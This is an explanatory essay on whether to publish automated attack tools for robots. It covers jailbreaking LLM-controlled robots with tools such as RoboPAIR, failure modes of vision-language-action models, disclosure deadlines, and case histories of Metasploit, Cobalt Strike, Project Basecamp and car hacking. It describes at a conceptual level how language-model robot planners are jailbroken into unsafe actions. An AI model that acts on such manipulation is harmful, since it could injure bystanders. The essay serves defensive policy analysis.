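# Publishing automated attack tools for robots: defensive value and misuse risk

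## Attack tools for robots and the choices about publishing them

An attack tool for robots is a program that automatically searches for ways to make a robot, or the AI model that controls it, fail or cause harm. University laboratories and security firms write such programs and publish many of them, some as descriptions in papers and others as downloadable code. A manufacturer can run a published tool against its own product and fix the flaws it finds, but someone who wants to take over another person's robot can use it too. Technology that can both protect and harm is called dual-use, and computer security researchers have argued for decades about how much dual-use work to publish.

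The attack tools discussed here target physical AI systems, which are machines that act in the physical world and are at least partly controlled by a learned model, a program whose behaviour comes from training on examples. Robots, drones and self-driving cars can all be systems of this kind. Many of the tools are red-team harnesses, software that runs many attacks or hard test cases against a system and scores the results. The usual score is the attack success rate, the share of attempted attacks that produce the unwanted behaviour. This rate does not measure how bad the behaviour was or whether anyone could have made the attempt outside a laboratory.

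### How a model steers a robot, and where it can go wrong

One common design uses a large language model, the kind of model behind chatbots, as the robot's planner. In the version that *Jailbreaking LLM-Controlled Robots* (Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues, 2024) describes, the model receives a person's request and reports from the robot about its state and surroundings. It returns a plan or code that calls functions from the robot's programming interface, a fixed list of things the machine can do, such as walking a given distance or taking a picture. Conventional control software then turns each call into motor commands. One of the robots tested was a Clearpath Jackal, a small wheeled research vehicle whose planner worked from typed requests and a partial map. That planner could not adjust the sensors, bypass the interface or dictate what the hand-written mapping and control software did.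 The damage a misled planner can do therefore depends a good deal on which functions the builder included in the interface.

A vision-language-action model (VLA) works closer to the motors. It is a type of robot policy, a learned model that controls a robot's movements based on its sensor data and instructions. A VLA takes in camera images and a written or spoken instruction and outputs movements, such as a small shift of the gripper or a new angle for each joint. The robot moves a little, the cameras supply new images, and the cycle repeats, often several times a second. A VLA usually produces no readable plan that a person or a filter could inspect before the robot moves. Some robots combine the two designs, with a planner choosing the next subtask and a VLA carrying it out.

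Robots controlled by language models and those controlled by vision-language-action models (VLAs) tend to fail differently. A language model has usually been trained to refuse harmful requests, and a jailbreak is an input that gets it to comply anyway. RoboPAIR, which Robey and colleagues published in 2024, automates the search for jailbreaks on robots. A VLA learns mostly from recordings of people performing tasks, which contain few or no refusals. Attacking one is often more like provoking an error than overcoming a refusal, and an odd phrasing or a changed camera angle may provoke the same error without an attacker.

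The robot's model is surrounded by ordinary software, such as the Bluetooth link to a phone app, the cloud account the owner uses to reach the robot, and the firmware that runs the hardware. A flaw in this software is a mistake in particular code, such as a missing password check. An attacker who exploits it may be able to command the robot directly, however well the model has learned to refuse. An engineer can correct the code, the maker sends out an update, and the flaw gets a CVE, an entry in the public international catalogue of known security flaws.

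A fault in the model has no single location. It is a tendency spread across millions or billions of numerical weights, and it appears with some inputs and not with others. The robot maker can retrain the model, filter its inputs or remove some of its functions, but a slightly different attack may still succeed after the old one stops working. The robot maker also may not control the model. According to Robey and colleagues, the voice assistant in the Unitree Go2, a commercial robot dog, passed its queries to OpenAI's GPT-3.5, so a lasting repair could depend on two companies.

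Reporting procedures were developed for software flaws, and a few firms have begun to extend them. VicOne, a car-security company that also handles reports about robots, covers "perception, decision-making, and actuation logic" alongside firmware in its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*. The policy still follows the usual steps of reproducing the problem, reserving a CVE, coordinating a fix with the vendor, and publishing. It is not obvious what would count as a fix for a learned tendency. The policy also excludes products at the end of their supported life, which is a problem for robots that owners may keep running for many years.

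The attacker's level of access matters as much as the kind of fault. Robey and colleagues distinguish three levels. With white-box access, the attacker has access to the whole system, including the model's weights, as when a developer has published the model. With gray-box access, the attacker has access to part of the system. With black-box access, the attacker can only send requests to the finished product, for instance by speaking to it. A high success rate with white-box access is weak evidence that a passer-by could succeed by speaking to the robot, unless the same inputs also work with black-box access.

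### What a publication saves an attacker

Publications about these weaknesses differ in how much work they leave for an attacker. A bare warning leaves nearly all of it, because it identifies the product in which someone found a flaw but doesn't describe the flaw. Project Zero, Google's team for finding unknown flaws in widely used software, began a trial of such warnings in July 2025. Willis (2025) announced that within about a week of reporting a flaw, the team would name the vendor, the product, the date of the report and the deadline, but give no technical details. The warnings appear on Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* page, which lists, for example, several reports that Apple received about its image-handling software on 30 October 2026.

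Aggregate results reveal a little more. A paper may report that an attack worked in most attempts on three robots without publishing the inputs that succeeded, and an attacker can learn from this that searching for such inputs is worth the effort. A benchmark, a fixed set of test cases with a scoring method, also saves an attacker the work of choosing goals and judging success. Its value to an attacker depends heavily on whether the cases include working inputs or only describe the behaviour to test for.

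An attack algorithm saves its user substantial work because it produces new inputs, possibly for machines its inventors never touched. The user still needs access to a target and enough skill to set up the algorithm. An exploit, which is working code or a working procedure that takes advantage of one specific flaw, takes less skill to use. Its user needs only a machine that still has the flaw and a way to reach it. Researchers often publish an exploit with a harmless effect as a proof of concept, to show that a flaw is real. An attacker may find it easy to replace that effect with a harmful one.

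The most advanced attack tools are AI agents that find new flaws by themselves, work that used to be expensive and that few people could do. They can search again after every repair. Some developers therefore offer vetted access, giving the tool or model only to users whose identity and purpose they have checked.

This ranking is by labour saved, and the harm may not follow the same order. An exploit helps a novice most on the day of release and becomes less useful as owners install the repair, whereas an algorithm helps a skilled user for longer. An exploit for a robot that exists in fifty copies may matter less than a benchmark for a model that controls fifty thousand robots. The differences in labour between the steps are also shrinking. A repair shows attentive readers what was wrong, and *Policy and Disclosure* (Silvanovich, 2026) argues that language models have made working back from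 a repair to an exploit so quick that defenders should assume no delay. If so, withholding the details of a repaired flaw delays attackers much less than it used to.

### Disclosure and its deadlines

Security researchers have standard names for the basic choices. Non-disclosure means everyone who knows about a flaw keeps it private, sometimes under contract. CERT/CC, the coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, passes reports between researchers and manufacturers. Its *Disclosure Choices* lists the motives for non-disclosure: vendors want to protect trade secrets and avoid bad press, and some finders hope that criminals will never discover the flaw. It is hard to study whether that hope comes true, because these cases are kept secret.

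Full disclosure means publishing all details at once, whether or not a fix exists, typically with a proof of concept. Its supporters argue that customers can then protect themselves, press the vendor or buy something else, and that other researchers can check the finding. CERT/CC also describes limited disclosure, in which the finder tells users enough to protect themselves but withholds the proof of concept or other technical details to slow attackers while the vendor works on a fix.

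Coordinated disclosure means telling the manufacturer first and publishing after a repair or a deadline. CERT/CC's *What is Vulnerability Coordination?* uses the term only when the two sides negotiate the timetable, and uses "responsible" disclosure when the finder imposes it. In everyday use, "coordinated" covers both. The deadline is there because a vendor could otherwise postpone the repair indefinitely. CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* gives a second reason: without a dependable route to publication, people who find flaws often feel they have to go public on their own to make the vendor act.

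The usual deadline of 90 days has also been adopted in robotics, where the robot-security firm Alias Robotics copied Google's policy word for word. The firm's *Introducing the Robot Vulnerability Database* presents a public list that then held more than 280 flaws, and claims that most vendors ignore security flaws completely. Alias Robotics sells security to robot makers, so it has an interest in making this claim. But if the claim is even partly right, deadlines in robotics will often pass without a repair, and publication will then amount to delayed full disclosure.

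The international standard ISO/IEC 29147, *Information technology — Security techniques — Vulnerability disclosure* (2018), contains requirements and recommendations for vendors on receiving vulnerability reports and telling users about remedies. ISO confirmed it in 2024 and has since marked it for revision. It applies to vendors who choose to practise disclosure and does not itself compel them to, though some laws now do. Government agencies from the United States, Japan, the Netherlands and Britain cite the standard in CISA's *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026). They ask vendors to avoid blanket non-disclosure agreements and silent fixes, which fewer users install because the release notes omit them. They also warn that a long embargo does not necessarily reduce risk, because someone else may find the flaw and embargoes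 with many participants tend to leak.

That reasoning is now leading to shorter deadlines. Project Zero used to wait up to 90 days for a repair and then allow another 30 for users to install it. It dropped the extra 30 days on 13 November 2026. Under the new policy, as Silvanovich sets it out, the team publishes the details 90 days after the report, repaired or not; the limit falls to 60 days on 2 February 2027 and to 30 on 3 January 2028. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) appeared three days after Project Zero dropped the extra 30 days. The AI company, whose models find many flaws in other people's software, will cut its own window from 90 days to 30 for high-severity and critical flaws and to 45 for the rest, starting with reports made on 1 January 2027. Anthropic says it increasingly sees different finders discover the same flaw, so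 a flaw no longer stays secret for three months. CERT/CC has a 45-day limit, with or without a repair, which its policy calls a pretty tough deadline for a large organisation but which will soon be one of the more lenient.

At their present speed, even large software companies would often miss a 30-day limit. Of the 57 repaired flaws from 2026 that Project Zero listed in early November, half took 42 days or less to repair, but only 19 took 30 days or less. Another six had passed the 90-day deadline unrepaired, five of them in Google's own Android and Pixel products. These companies have security staff and automatic updates, while a small robot maker may have neither.

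All three organisations make exceptions for slow repairs. CERT/CC extends its schedule when the remedy means changing a standard or a core part of an operating system. Anthropic agrees separate timelines for software that is hard to deploy, such as critical infrastructure. Silvanovich allows for rare exceptions such as the one Project Zero made for Spectre and Meltdown, two design flaws in computer processors. Robot repairs that require a new part or a workshop visit seem similar, though none of the organisations mentions robots in its exceptions.

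The idea of marginal risk underlies the dispute over disclosure deadlines. Marginal risk is the harm a release adds beyond what attackers could already do. Publishing a method that has circulated for a year adds little, but publishing one that nobody else would have found for a year adds up to a year of exposure. Frequent rediscovery therefore lowers the marginal risk of publishing, and it is the best argument for short deadlines. But that argument covers only people who can find flaws themselves. A packaged exploit might let a jealous neighbour use a flaw that two well-equipped teams could find but the neighbour could not.

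### What changes when the target can move

Most disclosure practice developed around data. A company can often restore lost files from a backup, but it cannot undo an injury such as a crushed hand. The injured person may also be a bystander who never bought the robot, accepted its terms or heard of its security updates. Alias Robotics's own database carries a warning that unauthorised tampering with running robots can seriously hurt people. Robots also take longer to repair. If a machine cannot take updates over the air, or needs a new component, the maker may have to recall it, and some owners will not respond.

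It is also hard to define a harmful command for a robot. A chatbot's developer can treat bomb-making instructions as harmful in nearly any conversation, but Robey and colleagues point out that an order to walk forward is harmless in an empty room and dangerous when a person stands in the way. A filter that reads only the words cannot tell these situations apart. Published tools are hard to judge for the same reason, because a list of "harmful actions" may consist of ordinary movements.

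Several things reduce the danger. The attacker often has to be close to the robot, whether within earshot, in front of its camera or in radio range. For example, UniPwn, an exploit for Unitree robots that its finders published before the flaw was fixed, worked over Bluetooth. Robots are also few and expensive compared with phones, which limits both the number of victims and the number of people who can practise attacks. Many robots also have an emergency stop.

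None of these limits is firm. An attacker with access to a cloud account does not need to be near the robot, there are millions of cars, and prices fall. An emergency stop works only if somebody sees the trouble in time and can reach the button, and suddenly stopping a drone in the air or a car on a motorway is itself dangerous. Scarcity also hurts defenders, because outside researchers cannot test a robot they cannot afford.

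How these considerations balance is hard to settle in the abstract, and there are enough past releases to look at instead. Five questions make a factory controller, a car, a chatbot and a robot dog comparable:

1. What did the publishers release, and what did they withhold? "They published the attack" can mean anything from a success rate to running code.
2. What was already public? Without this there is no estimating marginal risk.
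3. Who could repair the fault, and how fast? The answer may be the robot maker, a model supplier, the owner or nobody.
4. Who used the tool? Downloads show interest; documented use by manufacturers or by criminals is much better evidence, and much rarer.
5. What harm followed? A lack of reported injuries may mean that the release was safe, that few such machines were in use, or that nobody was in a position to trace an accident back to the tool.

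## Public exploit toolkits: Metasploit, Cobalt Strike and factory controllers

Computer security has the longest history of publishing attack tools, and Metasploit is the best known of them. The researcher H. D. Moore released it in 2003 as a free framework for writing and running exploits. The security firm Rapid7 bought the project in 2009 and still publishes the core as open-source software. Each exploit is packaged as a module that attacks one specific flaw. All modules work through the same controls, so a person who has learned to run one can run the others without understanding the flaws behind them. Professional testers use Metasploit to break into networks with the owner's permission, and investigators also regularly find traces of it in criminal break-ins.

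### The dispute over releasing exploits

The main argument for publishing such tools is that defenders cannot judge their protection without attacking it. A scanner that reads version numbers can list machines that may have a flaw, but running the exploit shows whether an attacker would get in. Running it again after a repair shows whether the repair worked.

Exploits also help defenders recognise attacks. *Set an Exploit to Catch an Exploit* (2026) describes a program that turns public proofs of concept into rules for detecting the same attacks in computer logs. Defenders had published detection rules for 37 of the 45 flaws it examined. For 33 of those 37, a proof of concept was public before the first rule, by a median of 22 days. During that time, the exploit was probably the most precise description of the attack available to defenders. But attackers could use it too, and most companies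 have nobody who can derive a detection rule from an exploit.

Some security firms do this work for their customers. *Death By 20,000 PoCs* (Peterson, 2026) describes a team at the security company VulnCheck that runs exploits on its own test machines and builds detection rules from them. The team collected more than 20,000 public exploits and analyses in 2025. It rejects many others, most often because they contain no exploit code, and AI-written fakes are now common for well-publicised flaws. A collection of working exploits, such as Metasploit, is therefore much more useful to both attackers and defenders than its size suggests.

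Critics answer that a tool written for defence is rarely used only for defence. Lagonsin (2026), in *Attackers weaponise public research within minutes*, reports a case that the security firm CrowdStrike investigated. Attackers took a publicly released program for detecting a flaw in cPanel, a control panel for web servers, turned it into an exploit with a minor code change, and used it in widespread attacks.

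Publishers also say that vendors ignore a flaw until somebody demonstrates it, and there is some support for this. *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?* (Arora, Nandkumar and Telang, 2006) cites earlier work by Arora and others which concluded that early disclosure leads vendors to release patches sooner. But a patch protects only the people who install it, and they seem harder to hurry. Kenna Security's *Responsible Exposure?* (2020) reports that releasing an exploit before a patch did not make companies treat the problem as more urgent. Kenna had a commercial interest in the subject, since it sold software for deciding which flaws to fix first, but the finding is plausible because a customer can do little about a flaw while there is no patch.

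Critics mainly object that a published exploit gives criminals a finished attack tool. In one of CrowdStrike's cases, a group linked to Belarus modified a public Linux exploit. Lagonsin reports that the group used it against a Ukrainian government body within a day of the exploit's release. A state-backed group could probably have written its own exploit eventually, so publication mostly saved it time, but less skilled attackers gain more.

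Publishers reply that serious attackers often know about the flaw already, in which case secrecy leaves only the victims uninformed. The marginal risk, meaning the risk that publication adds, varies from flaw to flaw. Some critics also question the search for flaws itself. Eric Rescorla argued in 2004, in work that Arora and colleagues discuss, that finding and disclosing flaws did not improve software enough to make the work worthwhile. Anthropic now reports that flaws are frequently rediscovered, which weakens that argument.

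### Measuring what publication does to attacks

The effect of publishing an exploit is hard to measure because researchers and attackers both favor serious, widespread flaws. Many attacks may therefore follow an exploit's release without being caused by it.

Arora and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by following the same flaws over time. Their data came from 14 honeypots, which are computers set up only to record attacks. The honeypots collected traffic during nine periods of about a week each between November 2002 and December 2003. The researchers matched this traffic against known attack patterns to count attempts to exploit 328 randomly chosen flaws, then compared flaws that were public but unpatched with flaws that were still secret.

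In a simple comparison of changes over time, publishing a flaw without a patch added 0.74 attacks per computer per day. A regression that allowed for permanent differences between the flaws gave an increase of 0.11. The larger figure is fragile because it averages eight comparisons between successive periods, and only the first three showed large increases, of between 1.66 and 2.58 with standard errors of about 2. The other five were close to zero. Only 44 of the 328 flaws attracted any attacks. The two methods also give opposite results for the effect of a vendor patching a flaw that is already public. Attacks fall by 0.48 a day in the simple comparison and rise by 0.17 in the regression.

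The study provides little evidence about exploit code in particular. Its exploit variable had no significant effect, but it recorded only whether an exploit existed for a flaw, not when the exploit came out, and it counted written explanations as exploits. Honeypots also miss attackers who pick a specific victim. On average, the first attack came 40 days after a flaw was published without a patch, but 16 days after one was published with a patch. Arora and colleagues concluded that attackers were learning from the patches, which language models have since made easier.

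A decade later, *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (Mitra and Ransbotham, 2015) used far more data, with 2.4 billion alerts from intrusion detection systems at 960 firms. These systems watch a network for signs of attack. The study compared flaws disclosed in full with flaws whose finders had first told the vendor or security firms. Attacks on the fully disclosed flaws started earlier, spread faster and reached more of the firms. The difference was larger when many flaws came out at once, which may mean that attackers take advantage of overworked defenders.

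The total number of attacks was about the same under both kinds of disclosure, because attacks on fully disclosed flaws also ended sooner. In a summary for LSE Business Review, Mitra and Ransbotham suggest that full disclosure speeds up countermeasures as well as attacks. They say their results do not show that limited disclosure is better. The same number of attempts can cause different amounts of harm, though, because many machines are still unprotected in the first week and few may be by the tenth.

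The comparison is also difficult because finders who disclose everything at once may be reacting to an unhelpful vendor or may have found an unusually simple flaw, and either could affect the attacks that follow. Detection systems also mostly recognise attacks that somebody has already described. Full disclosure provides that description early, so some attacks that seem to have happened sooner may only have been detected sooner.

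*Prioritization to Prediction, Vol. 6* (2020), by Kenna Security and the data research firm Cyentia Institute, looks directly at exploits released before a patch. It covers 473 flaws from 2019 that attackers exploited, along with repair records from hundreds of organisations. Attackers were ahead of defenders in about 9 of the 15 months studied, and in 12 of the 15 when exploit code preceded the patch. According to the report, early release also brought exploitation forward by 47 days. This is the best of these studies for judging the timing of an exploit's release, but it too compares different flaws, and code often becomes public before a patch because attackers are already using it.

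Attackers can exploit a flaw before anyone publishes it. *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* (Bonhomme and Dulaunoy, 2026) summarises a 2012 study by Leyla Bilge and Tudor Dumitraș, which used records from 11 million computers to identify 18 flaws that attackers had exploited before disclosure, for an average of 312 days. After disclosure, attacks on some of the flaws increased by up to 100,000 times. Secrecy had therefore kept the number of early victims small, although it had not prevented the attacks.

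More disclosure does not always produce more attacks. In April 2026 Anthropic gave a group of large American firms early access to Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model that is good at finding flaws. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) compared these firms mainly with Chinese and Russian technology companies, which had no access. The firms with access more than doubled their disclosures and repaired reported flaws as quickly as before, yet the number of flaws that attackers exploited did not change. The firms were largely finding flaws in their own products. The result supports publishing flaws that have a repair, but not working exploits for unrepaired ones.

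### How quickly attackers act now

Attackers now often act within hours of an exploit's release. Lagonsin reports, from CrowdStrike's November 2026 figures, that 91% of flaws with a public proof of concept were attacked within 48 hours, the fastest after 35 minutes. Cerrudo (2026), in *Hackers Exploit Flaws Within 35 Minutes, CrowdStrike Finds*, specifies that the 91% refers to flaws CrowdStrike had already observed attackers exploiting. The figure excludes public exploits that nobody used, so it doesn't show that nearly every published exploit leads to an attack.

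Most flaws never get a public exploit. In *Historical Analysis of Exploit Availability Timelines* (2020), Householder, Chrabaszcz and colleagues studied 75,807 flaws and estimated that 4.1% had public exploit code within a year. For the 3,164 flaws with an exploit, the median delay before its publication was 2 days and the mean was 91, because a few exploits came very late. The study measured the publication of exploits, not attacks. On GitHub, the main site for sharing code, the median gap between a flaw's CVE entry and the first exploit there fell from 6 days in 2023 and 2024 to 1 day in 2025, according to *GitHub Engagement Signals for CVE Prioritization* (2026).

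Several security firms measure the time to attack from when the flaw itself becomes public. CrowdSec's *What 500,000 servers saw* (2026) draws on reports from working servers, which avoids some of the weaknesses of honeypots. Of 332 exploited flaws, 36% were attacked within a day of publication and another 27% within a week. Rapid7's figure is similar, at 71% within a week, according to Pogorelec's *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure* (2026).

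Other estimates of the time to exploitation are in months. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) covers 495 flaws for which VulnCheck first recorded exploitation in the first half of 2026. The median time from CVE entry to evidence of exploitation was 80 days, down from 120 in 2025. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy report 298 days for flaws with evidence of exploitation after disclosure. These figures include old flaws that attackers began exploiting late, and many of the dates record when a catalogue listed the flaw, possibly long after the first attack. For a server owner deciding how quickly to install a patch, the early attacks matter more than the median.

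Recording errors can also make attacks appear to begin on the day an exploit is published, which biases any test of whether publication leads to attacks. In a first version of their measurements, Bonhomme and Dulaunoy found that 40% of the supposed exploitation dates were actually the dates on which someone had published an exploit, because one data collector had recorded each publication as an attack. After they corrected this error, the number of flaws apparently exploited before disclosure dropped from 458 to 86.

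It is also unclear whether the number of rapid attacks is growing. Garrity counted roughly 200 newly published flaws that attackers exploited within 31 days in the first half of 2026, about as many as in comparable periods of 2024 and 2025, although CVE entries had risen by 45% in six months. Garrity's earlier *State of Exploitation 2026* gives the share exploited on or before the day of their CVE entry as about 24% in 2024. The share was 29% in 2025 and 23% in the first half of 2026.

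An exploit that researchers publish after a patch cannot have started attacks that came before the patch, which limits how much can be blamed on publication. Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, puts the average time from patch to exploitation at 63 days in 2018, minus 1 day in 2024 and an estimated minus 7 days in 2025 (Help Net Security, *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*). The negative numbers mean that exploitation began before the patch on average, though a few very early attacks can be enough to make the average negative. A published exploit can still help later attackers, because many flaws stay unpatched for months. *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody's Finds* (Poireault, 2026) gives a median of 87 days for patching flaws known to be under attack.

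### Cobalt Strike and the market in stolen copies

Selling an attack tool only to approved customers, rather than releasing it openly, does not always keep it from other people. Cobalt Strike is the longest-running example. The program, developed in 2012, imitates an intruder who is already inside a network. Its main component, Beacon, runs on a compromised computer and carries out the tester's commands. Companies use Cobalt Strike to find out whether their staff would notice an intruder and what the intruder could reach.

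The software company Fortra bought Cobalt Strike in 2020. By then criminals were using pirated copies, mostly of older versions, downloaded from illegal marketplaces, according to The Record's *Malicious use of Cobalt Strike down 80% after crackdown, Fortra says*. Fortra could refuse to sell to a suspicious buyer, but this could not stop anyone from using a copy whose licence check had been removed.

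One such copy helped attackers break into Ireland's public health service in 2021. According to Microsoft, the attackers had taken over more than 80% of its computer systems by the time they demanded a ransom, and more than 100,000 people had to work offline. Microsoft also says that attackers using illegal copies tried to infect roughly 1.5 million devices over two years. Some of them would have found another tool if Cobalt Strike had not existed. Still, no published robot attack tool has documented criminal use anywhere near this scale.

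In the spring of 2023 Fortra, which owns Cobalt Strike, obtained a court order with Microsoft and Health-ISAC, an organisation through which healthcare providers share security information. The order let them seize internet domains tied to the criminal use of Cobalt Strike, as reported in SANS's *Microsoft, Health-ISAC, and Fortra Aim to Thwart Misuse of Cobalt Strike* (2023). In June 2024 Britain's National Crime Agency led an international police operation that took illegal copies offline. Tenable reports that hundreds were removed, and CyberMaterial (2025) says nearly 600.

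In March 2025 Fortra announced that the number of unauthorised copies of Cobalt Strike seen in use had fallen by 80% in two years. Fortra's *Cobalt Strike Takedown Effort Cuts Cracked Versions by 80%* (2025) adds that illegal copies in the United States now stay online for less than a week, which the company credits largely to automated notices to hosting providers. The percentage alone does not show how many copies remain, and Fortra has a commercial interest in reporting good news about its product.

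Mandiant's investigations also show a decline, however. Help Net Security reports that Beacon turned up in more than a quarter of them in 2021 and only 2% in 2025. The takedowns may explain part of this fall. Better detection probably explains another part, as do substitutes such as Sliver, an open-source program with similar functions that criminals have adopted. The crackdown made Cobalt Strike less useful to criminals, but the drop in Beacon use doesn't mean that attacks fell by the same amount.

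The crackdown also depended on Fortra's ownership of Cobalt Strike, because copying it without a licence is illegal and Fortra could go to court over the copies themselves. Metasploit and Sliver have licences that let anyone copy them, so their publishers cannot take down a copy for being unauthorised. Police can still pursue someone who uses either tool in a crime, but that is slower, and the person is often in a country that will not help.

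### GitHub and the Exchange exploit

The site that hosts an exploit can also remove it. Nearly half of the exploit links in CVE entries from 2018 to 2025 lead to GitHub, according to *GitHub Engagement Signals for CVE Prioritization*, so its rules affect a large share of public exploits. Microsoft has owned GitHub since 2018, and this ownership became part of a dispute in March 2021.

On 2 March 2021 Microsoft released emergency patches for Exchange, its email server software, because attackers were already using several flaws in it. Eight days later the Vietnamese researcher Nguyen Jang posted a proof-of-concept exploit on GitHub that needed some corrections before it would work. GitHub removed it within hours, saying that the code concerned a recently disclosed flaw under active attack.

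Some researchers accused Microsoft of protecting its own product. Tavis Ormandy, a researcher at Google, compared the exploit to Metasploit and argued that the benefit of sharing such tools with professionals outweighs the unavoidable harm of sharing them with attackers. Marcus Hutchins, who had helped stop the WannaCry computer worm in 2017, considered it reckless to release a nearly complete attack on Exchange servers while more than 50,000 of them were still unpatched.

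Their disagreement is largely about which attackers matter. At least ten hacking groups were exploiting the flaws by the day of Jang's post, so the most capable attackers learned little from his code. But criminals who had not yet worked out the attack could use the nearly complete exploit to skip most of the remaining work. Defenders could install a patch without seeing the exploit. Jang's code could help them test and detect the attack, but that was less urgent than patching.

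GitHub published a new policy for public comment in April 2021 and adopted a revised version that June. The policy explicitly allows dual-use security tools and exploits, and GitHub assumes that people who post them mean well. It forbids using GitHub to directly support unlawful attacks that cause technical harm, for example by delivering malicious programs or controlling infected computers from the site. The policy defines technical harm to include physical damage as well as lost data and interrupted service, so the term could cover an attack on a robot.

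In rare cases of very widespread abuse, the policy lets GitHub restrict a particular copy of a dual-use tool to disrupt an ongoing attack that relies on the site. GitHub usually does so by requiring visitors to log in, with removal as a last resort, and the code's owner can appeal. Under these rules GitHub would have had a weaker case for removing Jang's exploit, since the attackers were not using GitHub to deliver it. The policy leaves most publication decisions to researchers, including whether to publish before a fix exists.

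### Project Basecamp

Project Basecamp tried to use Metasploit to force repairs to industrial equipment. Factories, power stations and waterworks run on programmable logic controllers, which are small, rugged computers that read sensors and operate machinery such as valves and motors. Like robots, these controllers can damage equipment or injure people if they receive a bad command, and their owners may keep them for decades. Unlike a physical AI system, a controller follows a program that an engineer wrote, so its faults lie in ordinary software and hardware.

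Digital Bond, a consultancy headed by Dale Peterson, organised a group of volunteer researchers under Reid Wightman to test controllers and related devices. They presented their results in January 2012 at S4, the firm's conference in Miami. The devices included Schneider Electric's Modicon Quantum, Rockwell Automation's ControlLogix, a Koyo DirectLOGIC controller and two products used in electrical substations, General Electric's D20ME and the SEL-2032 communications device. The SEL-2032 held up much better than the others, whose faults included built-in passwords and weak protection against crashes.

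The most serious faults were often design flaws rather than programming errors. Several controllers accepted commands without a password from any computer that could reach them over the network. Security specialists call this "insecure by design". Peterson argued that vendors had known about many of the problems for years and had chosen not to fix them. Digital Bond therefore published without giving the vendors time to prepare fixes.

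The researchers worked with Rapid7 to release Metasploit modules, starting with the General Electric device in January and adding others over the next few months. One module could stop a Modicon Quantum, and another could read or replace the program it was running. Both needed network access to the controller but no password. Peterson hoped the modules would have the same effect as Firesheep, a 2010 program that helped push popular websites towards encryption by letting anyone on a shared wireless network take over other people's accounts.

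The US government's response team for industrial systems, ICS-CERT, issued alerts about the affected products. It said the researchers had not coordinated the release with the vendors, and it told operators to keep controllers off the internet and behind firewalls. This advice was sensible because operators could follow it without a vendor fix, and there was often no fix for the missing passwords. In February 2012, ICS-CERT warned more generally that exploit tools, search engines for exposed devices and growing interest from activist hackers were together raising the danger.

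Vendors fixed some of the programming errors. Rockwell, for example, released new firmware for several ControlLogix flaws during 2012. Controllers also accepted commands from any computer on the network, which took far longer to address because controllers have to use the same protocol to communicate, and changing it can mean changing a whole plant. The trade group behind the protocol that ControlLogix uses published a secured version in 2015, and a secured version of Modbus, another common protocol, followed in 2018. Owners then had to buy equipment that supported the secured versions.

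It is hard to say how much of this progress Basecamp caused. Stuxnet, the malware that damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant, came to light in 2010 and had already given the industry a strong reason to act. The comparison with Firesheep was also imperfect, because a website can switch on encryption for all its users at once, but a controller maker cannot do the same for machines in thousands of plants. Public pressure can hurry a vendor that has a practical fix, but if the fix is a new generation of hardware, the exploit may circulate for many years before most owners have that hardware.

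### How attackers have reached controllers since

None of the well-documented attacks on industrial controllers since 2012 is known to have used the Basecamp modules. The attackers either used access that the plant had left open or built their own tools. In December 2015 intruders stole the passwords of power company staff in Ukraine and used the operators' own control software to open circuit breakers remotely, cutting power to about 225,000 customers. The attack that blacked out part of Kyiv a year later used Industroyer, malware built to send commands in power grid protocols.

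In 2017 attackers entered a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia and reached its safety controllers, which shut equipment down before it becomes dangerous. Their malware, Triton, was specific to one Schneider Electric product line and exploited a previously unknown flaw. The attackers were discovered after they triggered a shutdown, apparently by mistake. They might otherwise have disabled the protection against an explosion or a release of toxic gas. A general module that stops a Modicon Quantum would have helped little with such a plan, which required detailed knowledge of the plant and its safety system.

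Other attacks needed no exploit. In November 2023, a group that US agencies link to Iran's Revolutionary Guards took control of a Unitronics controller at a water authority in Aliquippa, Pennsylvania. The group broke into Unitronics devices that were reachable from the internet and still had the default password or none. Staff at the authority switched to manual operation, and the water supply continued. US agencies later counted at least 75 compromised devices in the campaign. Publishing the default password in a Metasploit module would have helped these attackers very little, because the password was already in the manual.

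Malware called FrostyGoop had more serious effects in January 2024, when attackers used it against a heating company in Lviv, Ukraine. It sent ordinary Modbus commands to the heating controllers, which accepted them. More than 600 apartment buildings lost heating for almost two days in freezing weather. The malware exploited the same lack of authentication that Basecamp had publicised 12 years earlier, though on different equipment. The Modbus specification is public and software for sending Modbus commands is freely available, so the attackers did not need a Basecamp module.

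Public tools have helped attackers at an earlier stage. The intruders behind Triton used Mimikatz, a free program that extracts passwords from Windows computers, as they moved through the company's networks towards the plant. General tools like this work in almost any office, while a module for one controller is useful only where that controller is installed. This may explain why many criminals adopted Cobalt Strike and why there is so little evidence that attackers used the Basecamp modules.

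In April 2022 US agencies warned of a toolkit for attacking controllers from Schneider Electric and Omron. The security firm Dragos calls it Pipedream. Like Metasploit, it consists of modules, but its makers, who were probably working for a state, had kept it private. Investigators found it before any known destructive use. A capable attacker could therefore build such a toolkit without waiting for researchers to publish one.

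The Basecamp modules do not appear in known attacks, but this is only moderate evidence that their release did no harm. Few attacks on controllers become public, many controllers keep poor records of the commands they receive, and a plant may mistake a brief stoppage caused by an attack for a technical fault. An attacker could also have learned from a module and then written different code. The documented cases do show that serious attackers had other ways in, so the modules probably added little risk for the plants those attackers chose.

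## Car hacking: the 2015 Jeep research and the Kia and Hyundai thefts

Cars can kill people, are far more common than factory controllers, and are easy for almost anyone to get close to. In 2015, researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek published work on taking control of a Jeep over the mobile phone network. Nobody has confirmed a criminal use of their work. From 2021, videos on social media showed people how to steal certain Kias and Hyundais, and people died in the crashes that followed. None of the cars in either case was steered by a learned model.

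### Car research before the Jeep

In 2010 researchers at the University of Washington and the University of California San Diego showed that someone connected to a car's internal network could stop the engine or interfere with the brakes. A year later they did the same remotely. They did not publish the method or name the manufacturer, which put less pressure on the industry, according to Insurance Journal's *Staged Hacking Shows Vulnerability of Connected Vehicles* (2015). They told General Motors privately, and Wired later reported that the company took almost five years to fully protect its cars.

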